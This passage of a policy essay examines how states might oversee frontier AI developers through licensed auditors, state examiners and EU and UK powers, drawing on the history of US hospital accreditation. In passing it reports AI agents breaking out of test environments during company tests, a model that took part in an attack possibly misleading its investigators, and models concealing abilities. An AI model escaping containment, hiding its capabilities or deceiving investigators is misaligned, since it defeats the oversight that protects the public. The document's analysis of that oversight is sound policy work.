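The agency must also write procedures for suspending or ending a designation, taking account of six kinds of failing: departures from appropriate standards, material misrepresentation, conflicts of interest that impair independence, poor documentation, lapses in cybersecurity, and conduct that casts doubt on the auditor's integrity, objectivity or competence. All six concern the auditor's own behaviour, whereas Hadfield and Clark would have the government look at what happened at the companies the auditor oversaw. California's choice is more practical for rare disasters, because a falsified report leaves evidence even if no disaster follows.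 But an honest auditor with weak methods could keep its designation for a long time. The agency can guard against that only by examining methods closely when an auditor applies and whenever it reviews the criteria.

Industry will help shape those criteria, because the agency must convene working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies as well as safety experts. Where practicable, it must also align its criteria with existing audit standards and let companies reuse reports prepared for substantially similar requirements. A legal commentary on the law published by Mondaq mentions ISO/IEC 42001 audits as candidates, but stresses that acceptance would not be automatic.

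An IVO's first annual report is due no sooner than 12 months after designation. The IVO may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details if it explains the redactions and keeps the full version for five years. The law gives an IVO no right to see a developer's records, and no developer has to hire one.

The remaining incentive applies to lawsuits over harm from an AI system. The fact that an audit "has been performed" to a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. Mondaq's commentary describes the exact meaning as unclear but suggests that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. Read literally, the clause covers any such audit, whatever its result. A developer could present the audit as a sign of care, while a claimant could point to a warning in it that the developer ignored. This is fairer to injured people than a presumption in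 the developer's favour, but a developer with something to hide may decide that having no audit is safer.

The clause also depends on the standard used, and it does not require an IVO to have done the work. Its value will remain uncertain until the state's working groups identify some standards. SB 813 thus gives auditors government recognition but no guaranteed work or access, and little legal weight. It may still be useful, because a state that later decides to compel audits will already have a list of auditors it has examined. More than 200 AI researchers and evaluators asked for something similar in September, when they signed a letter calling for standards for independent evaluators, according to Jefferson Public Radio.

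### The auditor registry and the governor's order

AB 1405, SB 813's companion, covers more auditors but sets lighter requirements for them. From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California without registering, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). A covered audit assesses the controls an AI system needs to comply with state law. The ban makes registration work partly like a licence, but the state does not test auditors' competence before registering them. An auditor submits its contact details, any certifications, a description of its services in no more than 500 words, and a standard operating procedure.

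The substance lies in the rules that follow registration:

- An auditor may not assess a system or control that it materially designed, developed or operated.
- It may not assign someone who, in the previous 12 months, held material responsibility at the company for the subject of the audit.
- Individual auditors may not seek or accept a job with the company during the audit.
- The audit report must disclose matters within its scope that the auditor did not assess, and material gaps in access or evidence.

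An earlier draft barred auditors from working for a company for 12 months after auditing it. In the enacted version the ban ends with the audit, so an auditor could sign a favourable report and begin negotiating for a job with the company days later. The disclosure rule is stronger, because a developer that withheld its training records could no longer present the audit as complete to anyone who saw the report. But the auditor does not have to give the report to anyone except the company.

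Any member of the public can report misconduct by a registered auditor, and the law protects auditors' employees who do so. The agency may investigate, remove an auditor after giving it a chance to correct or contest the fault, and refer the case to the attorney general. Under a separate route for accountants, the law deems those who follow their profession's own rules to meet its requirements on independence and reporting, but it does not extend this treatment to AI companies. The state's accountancy board investigates complaints against these accountants.

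"We cannot expect industry to simply grade its own homework," Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the law's author, told CBS News (*California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*). Her law regulates auditors, but developers may still audit themselves. It may also leave out much of the work that matters for frontier models. An auditor who checked a company only against the White House Accord would apparently not need to register, because the Accord is not state law. An evaluator testing whether a model can help build a weapon might not need to either, unless the test was used to show compliance with a Californian statute.

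Newsom's order, N-9-26, told the agency to move faster than the two statutes require. According to Mondaq's commentary, the agency must publish the criteria and procedures for IVOs by 1 May 2027, eight months before the statutory deadline. The commentary gives two dates for the registry, 1 May 2027 in its main discussion and 1 December 2027 in its closing list of deadlines. December fits better with its remark that the order advanced some deadlines by about a year, since the statute allowed until January 2029. The ban on unregistered auditors still begins in 2029, because the legislature set that date.

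### Illinois, and the duty California dropped

Illinois's SB 315 requires annual audits from 1 January 2028, but the developer is the first to judge whether its auditor meets the law's conditions on independence and experience. A developer could choose an accounting firm that knows little about frontier models, or a small group of model testers who have done little auditing, and argue that either had appropriate experience.

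California's designation could help to settle such arguments. The agency's criteria are due in May 2027, which would leave it eight months to designate its first IVOs before Illinois's audits begin. A developer that hired one could point to a state's finding that its auditor was competent. The Illinois law, as summarised by lawyers, doesn't require this, but having California vet auditors for audits prompted by Illinois would resemble the recognition across jurisdictions that Hadfield and Clark hope for. The arrangement would fail if too few evaluators applied, or if developers found unrecognised auditors cheaper.

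An early version of California's SB 53 would have required outside audits, but legislators removed that requirement before passing the bill in 2025. The law now requires the largest developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, to publish a safety framework and regularly send the state summaries of their risk assessments. All frontier developers must report serious incidents and publish information about new models.

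Ziosi and colleagues (2026) defend SB 53's approach in *Trust but Verify*, a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They argue that because AI changes so quickly, rules written too early may lock in bad practice, while rules written too late leave the public exposed. SB 53 therefore leaves companies to design their own precautions, requires them to disclose evidence, and allows public bodies to verify what they say. This is a good argument for leaving technical methods open but a weaker one for leaving out auditors, who would produce the kind of evidence the law is meant to generate. Ziosi and colleagues themselves say that California needs to strengthen its evaluation system.

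Without an audit, the state relies on companies to be truthful and on whistleblowers to expose those that are not. A large developer that makes a materially false statement about its compliance faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for the smallest company the rule covers.

California's legislators have accepted compulsory audits for some AI products. SB 1119, which Newsom signed in September 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots (AI programs used for company or conversation) to undergo independent child-safety audits, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*. The state does not require audits of companies that train models capable of serious cyberattacks.

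### The November report

Newsom's order also asked experts whether the state should go further. They considered whether to station IVOs permanently inside frontier developers, whether IVOs should verify the documents that developers file under SB 53, and how to shut down a dangerous model. The resulting state report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out on 18 November 2026. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), "the state, not companies themselves," should set baseline standards for AI developers. Independent testing and verification would become compulsory during training, development and deployment. That timing matters because this year's break-ins happened during the companies' own tests, and an auditor who arrived only before a product launch could have missed them.

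IVOs would need a licence, which the state could revoke if an auditor lacked independence or technical expertise, according to CalMatters. The report also recommends that developers report critical safety incidents within 48 hours, down from the current 15 days, and that legal protections for whistleblowers cover contractors and former employees. These measures would make licensing more effective, because an official who learned of an escape within two days, or heard from a former employee that an auditor had ignored one, would have a basis for judging that auditor before any catastrophe occurred.

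The plan resembles Hadfield and Clark's in most respects, with compulsory oversight by licensed private bodies to standards that the state sets. But the report asks California to consider having officials assign auditors rather than letting developers choose them, partly because auditors feel what Rif Saurous, who works at METR, called "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies. An auditor who does not need to win the next contract is freer to be strict. However, Hadfield and Clark rely on competition for clients to fund better methods, and assignment would remove that competition unless the state rewarded good auditors with more work. This could be a serious loss, since the methods for testing frontier models are still immature.

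The power to punish would also stay with the state. Officials could order an immediate shutdown if a company refused to contain a dangerous system, and they could limit the use of AI to design more powerful AI. This is sensible because a private body that depended on clients' fees would find it hard to stop a client's most valuable project.

One recommendation would add a surcharge to developers' audit fees to fund CalCompute, a public computing service. The surcharge would do little harm if audits were compulsory, but while they are voluntary it would discourage the audits that legislators want to promote.

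State-licensed auditors would still depend on the small circle of people who understand frontier models. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a member of the group that wrote *Trust but Verify*, is now Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, and in that role he welcomed the November report's attention to independent evaluation. Another member of the group now works for California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives developers' incident reports, and one of the group's advisers has moved to OpenAI.

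The report has no legal force, so the legislature would have to pass a law to make verification compulsory and turn designation into a licence. CalMatters reported that members could propose bills once they returned to Sacramento on 7 December. Newsom, who has promoted the report as a blueprint for legislation, will leave the decision to his successor, Xavier Becerra. Becerra promised to work quickly with legislators to put "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority into law," but that promise does not mention auditors.

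## The case for examination by the state itself

Under California's November plan, private firms would still do the examining, and some critics think that is a mistake however strictly the state licenses them. The developer and the auditor both gain if an audit is quick, cheap and favourable. The people an escaped agent or an engineered virus might harm are not party to the audit contract, so they cannot insist on a stricter auditor. *Required Evaluations* (2024), part of a report by NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, quotes a civil society group that was already suspicious of any regime that "outsources key aspects of the process to industry".

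### Scholl's objection to a market in audits

In *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, independent policy analyst Keller Scholl criticises the schemes proposed by Fathom and by Hadfield and Clark, in which licensed auditors compete for developers' business. Scholl expects auditors to treat the government's standard as the most they need to do, because an auditor who tests for more would take longer and charge more, and developers would hire a rival that does the minimum.

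Government-certified credit rating agencies still gave top ratings to bad mortgage securities before the 2008 crash. Scholl points out that the penalties took about a decade to arrive and never threatened an agency's survival, while a strict agency would have lost business at once. An auditor that earned an extra $5 million a year for ten years by being lenient, then paid a $20 million fine, would still be $30 million ahead.

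Scholl also doubts that governments would close a large auditor. Arthur Andersen's clients abandoned it after the collapse of Enron, the energy company whose accounts it had approved, but governments have spared other large accounting firms for fear of leaving too few. The accountants of FTX, a failed cryptocurrency exchange, paid a fine of just $745,000. He also doesn't expect AI developers' customers to demand strict audits, since they would bear little of the damage from a catastrophe and some might take a light audit as a sign that the developer concentrates on useful features.

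Scholl's reasons point towards a public examiner, which has no clients to lose, though he does not say who should examine developers instead. His comparison with rating agencies fits failures that stay hidden better than those that surface quickly. The Hugging Face break-in came to light in the month it happened, so an auditor that had approved OpenAI's test environments would soon have had to explain its approval. If a model concealed its abilities, the auditor's mistake could go unnoticed for years.

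Scholl was answering Andrew Freedman, Fathom's chief executive, who had argued that verifiers working to government standards could "insulate the facts" from the "coercive choices" of politics. Scholl replied that vaccines are safe, but the facts have not kept them out of politics. In an August article in Fortune (2026), Freedman and Hadfield defended a verification market on other grounds. They argued that the proposed FRONTIER Act would create one and draw engineers and evaluators into a profession separate from the developers. Fathom's doubts about governments' technical capacity are also an argument against a public examiner.

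This explains well who could find a fault, but not why an auditor who found one would report it when the client can switch to another auditor. Freedman and Hadfield hope verification will become a trusted signal, as financial audits did. This will discipline auditors only if somebody discovers which of them missed faults.

### State examiners inside firms

American banking has a working model of direct examination. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a federal agency, stations its own examiners inside the largest national banks, where they read files and question staff throughout the year. The banks cannot dismiss these examiners. They pay the fees that fund the agency, but the agency sets those fees. An examiner placed at OpenAI on the same terms could have watched the July tests as they ran.

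State examination of banks has failed when banks could choose their regulator. In 2007 Countrywide, a large mortgage lender, moved to the Office of Thrift Supervision, which was funded by fees and had a reputation for leniency. Congress abolished that office after the financial crisis. Examiners can also be slow to act. After Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, the Federal Reserve's review found that its supervisors had not made the bank fix known weaknesses quickly enough.

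*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compared nine audit regimes, eight American and one European. Public bodies did more of the auditing where failures could badly hurt outsiders, the risks were uncertain, checks were expensive and the evidence was sensitive. Federal staff are heavily involved in certifying aircraft, for instance, while private auditors check the security of radio devices and the government assesses only the auditors. Frontier AI may well resemble aircraft in these respects, and it has few developers, so the number of examinations would be manageable.

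Stein and colleagues therefore propose that public bodies, or experts they appoint, take part directly in tests that need access to a model's inner workings or produce dangerous information, such as how to use the model to make a weapon. Private auditors could check governance, most security controls and standard benchmarks under public supervision. The researchers' comparison with other industries shows how governments have divided the work, but it did not measure whether those divisions improved safety.

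### The European Commission's powers

The European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce the AI Act against developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. According to Wilson Sonsini (2026), it can demand documents, get access to models to evaluate them, require a developer to reduce a risk, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine is €600 million, far above any penalty in California's SB 53.

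Under the part of the Act set out in the European Commission's *Article 92*, the Commission's AI Office may evaluate a model when a developer's documents are not enough to show whether it complies, or to investigate a systemic risk, meaning a large-scale danger to the Union. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) describes the access it can demand:

- The Commission may ask for source code, the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and the computers that run it, up to every level of access that employees have.
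- It may make the developer switch off logs that would record what the examiners did. Otherwise a developer could study the tests and prepare its next model for them.
- Before appointing an outside expert, it must take account of any contract the expert has had with any developer in at least the previous 12 months. Apollo Research, which now works for OpenAI, might struggle to qualify.
- In an emergency it may keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings, if it has initial evidence of a breach.

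A scientific panel of 60 independent experts, which the Commission set up on 1 June 2026, advises the AI Office. If the panel suspects that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk" to the Union, it can issue a "qualified alert", and the Commission may then use its powers to assess the matter, according to ai-act-law.eu. The alert does not oblige the Commission to act. A third of the panel's members can also ask the Commission to demand documents from a developer, as The Next Web reported. *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the Commission planned to rely on these alerts for the year before its full powers began. The Commission appointed the panel ten months into that year.

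So far the Commission has mostly asked questions. It sent its first binding requests for information on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set covered safety, security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of released models. The other, sent to more than 30 companies, covered copyright and training data. In September the Commission said it was building its own secure test environments to examine advanced models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

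Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, convened the scientific panel on 9 October. On the panel's advice, the AI Office requested information from OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents' break-ins, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. The companies' replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites unnamed people who expected formal proceedings in December or January, but a spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information". Four months after gaining the power to examine a model against its developer's wishes, the Commission had apparently not used it.

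Its reach is also in dispute. Some lawyers argue that the Act covers only models already on the market. Punto Informatico reports that a Commission official told reporters the rules would not apply during testing, but would apply once a model left the test environment and affected the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. On that reading, the Commission could investigate an escape but could not inspect the tests beforehand. The Commission has an argument for going further, because Article 55 requires developers of the riskiest models to assess and reduce risks that arise during development, as KultureGeek notes.

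### Britain's AI Security Institute

Britain's institute has no legal right to examine models, but it has been testing them for much longer. The government founded it in November 2023, and it tested 16 models in its first year, "ahead of statutory powers", according to MLex's *UK AI Safety Institute tests 16 models in first year*. It relies instead on agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and others, as ARY News' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* reports. Under these agreements, it evaluated Anthropic's Claude Mythos in 2026 and showed that the model could exploit security weaknesses. It has also had deep access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems and worked with both companies to strengthen their safeguards, according to Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security*.

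This record gives some support to the claim that developers give access to examiners who cannot punish them. But a developer that dislikes the institute's findings can offer it less access next time, much as a client can drop a private auditor. In July the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group, praised the institute's technical skill but said its work had no connection to regulatory action. The group proposed a separate regulator with powers to compel access and set conditions for a model's release, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). In August the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, defended the voluntary system without ruling out legislation, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026).

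### Staff, money and politics

Direct examination needs many more officials than supervising private auditors does. Stein and colleagues counted the federal staff who audit in several American industries and scaled the numbers to the US generative AI industry, which was worth $25 billion in 2024. They call the results rough first estimates.

| Regime | Public staff | Scaled to the AI industry |
|---|---|---|
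| Cybersecurity of nuclear plants | 40 | 1,250–2,000 |
| Aviation | 1,800 | 600–900 |
| Medical devices | 1,200 | 100–200 |
| Company accounts | Fewer than 30 | Fewer than 30 |

The EU's AI Office had just over 140 staff this year, about 40 of them in its safety unit (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). In July, the Commission added 38 people to monitor AI companies (McNeil, 2026, *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*). Even if all 38 joined the safety unit, it would have about 80 people, fewer than the lowest estimate for direct examination. Developers can also outbid a government for the same engineers. However, Stein and colleagues observe that public bodies in aviation and medicine learned by examining products themselves, and that this experience later let them write standards and hand more of the work to private auditors.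 Governments may therefore need to examine frontier models for some years before they can supervise auditors well.

Computing costs are a smaller obstacle. METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face attack used $400,000 of computing, so 20 such inquiries would cost a government $8 million. The choice of tools is harder. METR used an OpenAI model to read more than 70,000 messages, and a version of that model had taken part in the attack. According to The Next Web, the investigators could not rule out that the model had misled them. A state examiner would face the same problem unless it had a capable model from another source or many more human readers.

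Ministers can also redirect a state examiner. GovInsider's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute* reports that in February 2025 the British government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Foreign governments can interfere too. In June 2026 Anthropic cut access to two powerful models to comply with a US national security order, and Virkkunen responded that Europe was not a "security risk", according to The Star's *EU tech chief says Europe 'not a security risk'* (2026). A European right to inspect a model is of little use if the US government forbids the developer to provide it. The case for Freedman's wish to keep the facts away from politics is strongest here, although a government that licenses auditors can also put pressure on them.

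The public may also learn little from a state examination. The Commission has not named the companies that received its August questions on safety, and its rules protect business secrets. Some results have to stay secret because they would help attackers. But if an examiner published nothing, outsiders could not tell whether it had been thorough or lenient. It could at least publish which model it tested, for which risks, and whether the developer had to change anything.

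### Re-testing a sample of private audits

Under a mixed design, private firms would do most audits and state examiners would repeat some of them. This is close to the advice of Stein and colleagues that public institutes should review other auditors' work. The design would address Scholl's complaint about late penalties, because officials could catch a lax auditor within months, before any disaster.

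Suppose private auditors examine ten developers a year and the state re-tests three of them, chosen at random. If an auditor approves a dangerous developer, there is a 30 per cent chance that the state will re-test that developer. If the re-test finds the fault half the time, the auditor's chance of exposure is 15 per cent a year, or about 39 per cent over three years. To make leniency unprofitable for an auditor earning $2 million from the client, the penalty would have to exceed $2 million divided by 0.15, or about $13 million, which is nearly 18 times the fine that FTX's accountants paid. The state could also bar the auditor from taking new clients for a year, which is a more credible threat than closing the firm.

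A fair comparison would require the developer to keep the exact version of the model that the auditor examined, and the auditor to keep its test materials. Even then, a different result might mean only that the state's testers were better at drawing out the model's abilities, so the auditor should have a chance to explain the difference before any penalty.

The state would also need a right of access to the model. California's SB 813 does not give its agency that right, and Britain's institute would have to ask for access. The Commission could demand access under Article 92 of the AI Act if it met the conditions for an evaluation. It may already have learned from its August questions about outside evaluations which ones to repeat.

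## Hospitals: the Joint Commission before and after Medicare

The United States used a mixed design of this kind for hospitals for half a century. Private accreditors inspect most hospitals, a federal agency approves the accreditors, and until the pandemic state inspectors reinspected a sample of hospitals for faults the accreditors had missed. The largest accreditor, the Joint Commission, which now also offers the AI certification for hospitals, began with no government backing. Its history is therefore evidence on whether an accreditor can last on its reputation and on what changes once the government relies on it.

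### Approval by surgeons

The American College of Surgeons, a professional society founded in 1913, asked applicants for membership to submit records of their operations. Many hospitals kept such poor records that the College could not judge the applicants. In 1917 it wrote a one-page Minimum Standard that required hospitals to have an organised staff of licensed doctors, regular meetings to review their results, a complete record for every patient, and a laboratory and X-ray department.

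The College began inspecting hospitals in 1918. Of the first 692 it visited with at least 100 beds, only 89 passed. The failures included some famous hospitals, and by most accounts the College's leaders burned the list in a New York hotel furnace to keep it from the press.

Accreditation was fully voluntary at that time. A hospital that failed could carry on as before, though it might find it harder to attract good surgeons. Even so, more than 3,200 hospitals held the College's approval by 1950. This is strong evidence that an accreditor without legal powers can spread a basic standard through a profession, although the standard was modest and took three decades to spread.

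The programme had by then become too expensive for the College. In 1951 it joined the American Medical Association, the American Hospital Association, the American College of Physicians and the Canadian Medical Association to found the Joint Commission on Accreditation of Hospitals, later shortened to the Joint Commission. Associations of the doctors and hospitals under inspection therefore governed the Commission. It began charging hospitals for their inspections in 1964, before the federal government had any role.

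### Medicare's bargain

In 1965 Congress created Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for people aged 65 and over. Officials needed some assurance that thousands of hospitals were safe enough to pay, but they had few inspectors of their own. They also needed the co-operation of doctors, whose main association had fought the law. Congress therefore deemed hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission, a private body, to meet almost all the federal health and safety conditions. It also barred the government from setting conditions higher than the Commission's comparable standards.

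Accreditation stayed voluntary in law, and the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, which runs Medicare, still describes it as voluntary (CMS, 2026). A hospital could decline the Commission's accreditation and ask a state agency to inspect it instead. But a hospital that refused both could not receive Medicare payments, which few general hospitals can do without. The Commission's approval had become a way to qualify for this money, a role it did not have when the Commission was founded.

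Congress took back control in stages. In 1972 it allowed the government to set hospital standards higher than the Commission's. It also told the government to check the Commission's inspections by re-inspecting some of the hospitals, and to report the results every year. The government could then find out if the Commission was inspecting badly, but had no practical way to dismiss it, because the Commission's status was written into the statute.

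The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, pointed to this gap in 2004. It reviewed 500 accredited hospitals that state inspectors had re-examined between 2000 and 2002. The inspectors had found serious deficiencies at 157 of them, and the Commission had found none at 123 of those. In 2008 Congress ended the Commission's special status and made it apply for approval like its rivals, with full effect from 2010. Until the 2008 law, the government had relied on the Commission for 43 years without the power to turn it down, and for the first seven of those years it had no duty to check the Commission's work.

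### How deeming works now

An accreditor that wants its approval to count for Medicare submits its standards and methods to CMS. CMS checks that the standards meet or exceed the federal ones, and reviews how the accreditor trains its inspectors, handles complaints and funds its work. The public has 30 days to comment. According to *Medicare Program; Strengthening Oversight of Accrediting Organizations (AOs)* (2026), CMS must decide within 210 days of receiving a complete application, and an approval lasts at most six years. In June 2025, CMS announced its latest renewal of the Joint Commission's hospital programme in *Medicare and Medicaid Programs; Application From The Joint Commission* (2025).

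An accredited hospital gets an unannounced visit at least every 36 months. Inspectors watch staff treat patients, read medical records, and check the building and the qualifications of staff. Their findings fall into three grades:

- A standard-level deficiency is a failure in one aspect of a federal condition.
- A condition-level deficiency is serious enough to limit substantially the hospital's capacity to give adequate care, or to harm patients' health and safety.
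- Immediate jeopardy means that a failure has caused serious injury or death, or is likely to.

A hospital seeking deemed status for the first time must be refused if it has a condition-level fault, but can try again after fixing it. A hospital that already has the status usually keeps it while it carries out a plan of correction. Refusals are rare. In the 2021 fiscal year, the Joint Commission reported four refusals and 913 initial and renewal inspections of hospitals, according to CMS's *FY 2022 Report to Congress (RTC)* (2025). The pandemic disrupted inspections that year. CMS also found that accreditors sometimes graded a fault as less serious than their own inspectors' notes justified, which would make refusals rarer than they should be.

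The hospital receives the inspection report, and accreditors send information on their findings to CMS. The public can see whether a hospital is accredited but generally not what the inspectors found, because federal law restricts the government from releasing accreditors' hospital reports. CMS proposed in 2017 to require accreditors to publish them but withdrew the proposal within months. State inspectors' reports on complaints about the same hospitals are public, so patients may learn more from these reports than from routine accreditation inspections.

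Hospitals can choose among four accreditors or a state agency, but most choose an accreditor. In 2021, 82 per cent of the hospitals in Medicare had deemed status through accreditation, and the Joint Commission accounted for 2,922 of the 3,509 hospital accreditations. Speed is part of the reason health care facilities choose accreditors. CMS tells state agencies to give low priority to first inspections of new facilities that an accreditor could inspect instead. A new hospital that relied on the state might wait a long time, so newcomers pay an accreditor to start receiving Medicare payments sooner.

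### What the second inspections found

The re-inspections that Congress ordered in 1972 eventually covered every accreditor and several kinds of facility. State inspectors made a full visit within 60 days of the accreditor's, without knowing what it had found. If they recorded a condition-level fault and the accreditor had recorded nothing comparable, even at the lower grade, CMS counted the fault as missed. A single missed fault made the accreditor's whole inspection count as a failure. The "disparity rate" is the share of re-inspections that found such a failure.

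The latest published figures are old because CMS suspended these visits in March 2020. The last column below leaves out hospitals where the state found nothing serious, so it differs from CMS's measure.

| Accreditor and period | Hospitals re-inspected | State found a serious fault | Accreditor missed at least one | Disparity rate | Missed, as share of hospitals with a serious fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
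| All, Oct 2018–Sept 2019 | 99 | 48 | 42 | 42% | 88% |
| All, Oct 2019–Mar 2020 | 40 | 19 | 18 | 45% | 95% |
| Joint Commission, Oct 2018–Sept 2019 | 88 | 43 | 37 | 42% | 86% |
| Joint Commission, Oct 2019–Mar 2020 | 26 | 11 | 10 | 38% | 91% |

These rates are alarming, but the last column exaggerates the problem. Hospitals had up to 60 days to fix the faults the accreditor found, so the faults that remained when state inspectors arrived were disproportionately ones the accreditor had missed. The disparity rate does not have this bias, because a hospital that fixed everything still counts in the total.

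Accreditors have other objections, and CMS concedes several of them. A fault may have appeared after the accreditor left, which is plausible for a blocked fire exit but hardly for a building that never had proper fire doors. The samples are also small. With 10 failures in 26 inspections, the Joint Commission's true failure rate could have been anywhere from about 22 to 57 per cent, so the fall from 42 to 38 per cent is too small to show a real improvement.

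The rule that one missed fault counts as a complete failure is also harsh. States re-inspected five psychiatric hospitals in late 2019 and early 2020. The Joint Commission had caught some of the same faults as the state at each hospital, but its disparity rate was 100 per cent because it had missed at least one at each.

Many of the missed faults concerned buildings rather than treatment. In the 2020 figures, the Joint Commission missed a fault in the physical environment at 35 per cent of hospitals and one in health and safety at 8 per cent. This is not reassuring, because the pattern was reversed in 2019, when the rates were 23 and 31 per cent.

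Even after these allowances, the results point to a weakness in the accreditors' inspections. State inspectors working blind found serious problems at nearly half of the hospitals that a private accreditor had just inspected, and the accreditor had usually missed at least some of them. CMS's other scores did not reveal this weakness. From 2017 to 2019 accreditors averaged between 85 and 99 per cent on measures such as sending notification letters and keeping a database up to date. CMS dropped the measures in 2020 after recognising that they were administrative and did not assess how well accreditors inspected hospitals. A public authority that supervises AI auditors could easily make the same mistake, because paperwork is much easier to score than the quality of an audit.

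### Watching the inspectors instead

CMS has now abandoned the second inspection. From 2018 it tried having state staff accompany the accreditor's team and score its work, and it resumed this method in 2024 after a pause. According to the Joint Commission's *Understanding CMS Validation Surveys and Disparity Rates*, CMS's contractors send as many observers as the accreditor sends inspectors, and the observers make no inspection of their own. A rule that CMS issued in June 2026 makes direct observation the standard method. The American Hospital Association says CMS is phasing out the second inspections to reduce the burden on providers.

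Observation lets an official see when an inspector skips an operating theatre or accepts a manager's word without checking. It also spares the hospital a second inspection within two months and avoids disputes about whether a fault was there earlier. But inspectors who know that an official is scoring them will probably take more care than usual, and an observer who follows the accreditor's team will tend to see what the team sees. Unlike the blind second visit, observation cannot measure what ordinary inspections miss.

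CMS proposed in 2024 to track both an "outcome" and a "process" disparity rate, but its summary of the final rule mentions only the process rate. State agencies will still investigate complaints at accredited hospitals, which gives officials some independent evidence, but only about hospitals that somebody has complained about. The accreditors' best objection to second inspections is that the hospital may have changed since the first. This objection would not apply to repeating the tests in an AI audit if the developer preserved the model.

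Finding failures did little to discipline the accreditors, either. CMS re-inspected hospitals after only about 7 per cent of accreditors' visits in 2019, and the Joint Commission kept its approval despite a high disparity rate. If CMS had withdrawn that approval, states would have had to inspect up to 2,900 more hospitals, or much smaller accreditors would have had to take them on. This gives some support to Scholl's fear that governments will not close a large auditor. The 2026 rule adds a milder sanction, requiring an accreditor with unacceptable scores to publish a plan of correction. Credentialing Resource Center's *CMS issues final rule to enhance AO oversight* gives the deadline as 10 business days.

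### Selling advice to the inspected

Hospitals pay the accreditors that inspect them, and some accreditors also sell them advice on how to pass. The Joint Commission does this through an affiliate, Joint Commission Resources. Such services can include a mock inspection and a written report of the faults found. In September 2017 a Wall Street Journal article questioned accreditors' performance and the overlap between their inspecting and consulting businesses. CMS began an investigation, and in December 2018 it asked the public whether the overlap was a conflict of interest.

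The 128 responses divided about evenly on whether there was a conflict. Accreditors and the hospitals that used their advice mostly saw none. They argued that accreditors understand the federal conditions better than anyone else, that their advice makes patients safer, that it brings in little income, and that internal firewalls separate advising from accrediting. Some said CMS already had an adequate firewall policy, but CMS had none.

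Critics, including patient groups and one accreditor, replied that an accreditor that sells advice might overlook faults to make the advice seem effective, or exaggerate them to sell more. NCHR, a health research group that takes no money from companies whose products it studies, argued that the practice undermines the integrity of accreditation.

CMS accepts that advice improves care, but points out that hospitals can buy it from consultants who have no say in their accreditation. That seems enough to answer the claim that the accreditor must provide it. Nobody in this dispute produced evidence that hospitals that bought advice received gentler inspections, but the hospitals' reports are mostly secret, so outsiders would have struggled to find any.

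In 2024 CMS proposed to bar accreditors from advising a facility before its first inspection, during the 12 months before a renewal, or in response to a complaint about it. The final rule, which takes effect on 16 June 2027, bans mock inspections before a facility's first inspection and limits the timing of others. It also bars accreditors' owners and employees from taking part in inspecting a facility in which they or their immediate families have an interest, according to a fact sheet from CMS (2026). CMS had found two inspectors who also worked for facilities that their accreditors were assessing.

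Accreditors' board members often run hospitals that the accreditors inspect, an older conflict of interest that is harder to remove. CMS asked for comments on whether this was acceptable, but its fact sheet on the final rule does not list board members among those the ban covers. The associations that founded the Joint Commission chose this arrangement because it brought expertise and the profession's consent. SAFA, the standards body that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are planning, would start with a similar arrangement.

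### Whether accredited hospitals do better for patients

*Association between Patient Outcomes and Accreditation in US Hospitals* (Lam, Figueroa and colleagues, 2018), in the British medical journal BMJ, compared patient outcomes under the two routes into Medicare, private accreditation and state inspection. The study covered 4,400 American hospitals, of which 3,337 were privately accredited (2,847 of them by the Joint Commission) and 1,063 relied on state inspection. It included more than 4.2 million patients aged 65 or over, admitted for 15 common medical conditions or six common kinds of surgery, and adjusted the results for differences between patients.

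| Within 30 days | Accredited hospitals | State-inspected hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths, medical conditions | 10.2% | 10.6% |
| Deaths, surgery | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Readmissions, medical conditions | 22.4% | 23.2% |
| Readmissions, surgery | 15.9% | 15.6% |

Only the difference in medical readmissions, eight patients per thousand, was statistically significant by the threshold the researchers set in advance. The difference in medical deaths, four per thousand, fell just short of it. Patients rated the state-inspected hospitals slightly higher, at 3.4 stars against 3.2. The researchers found no significant differences in deaths or readmissions between hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission and those accredited by its rivals.

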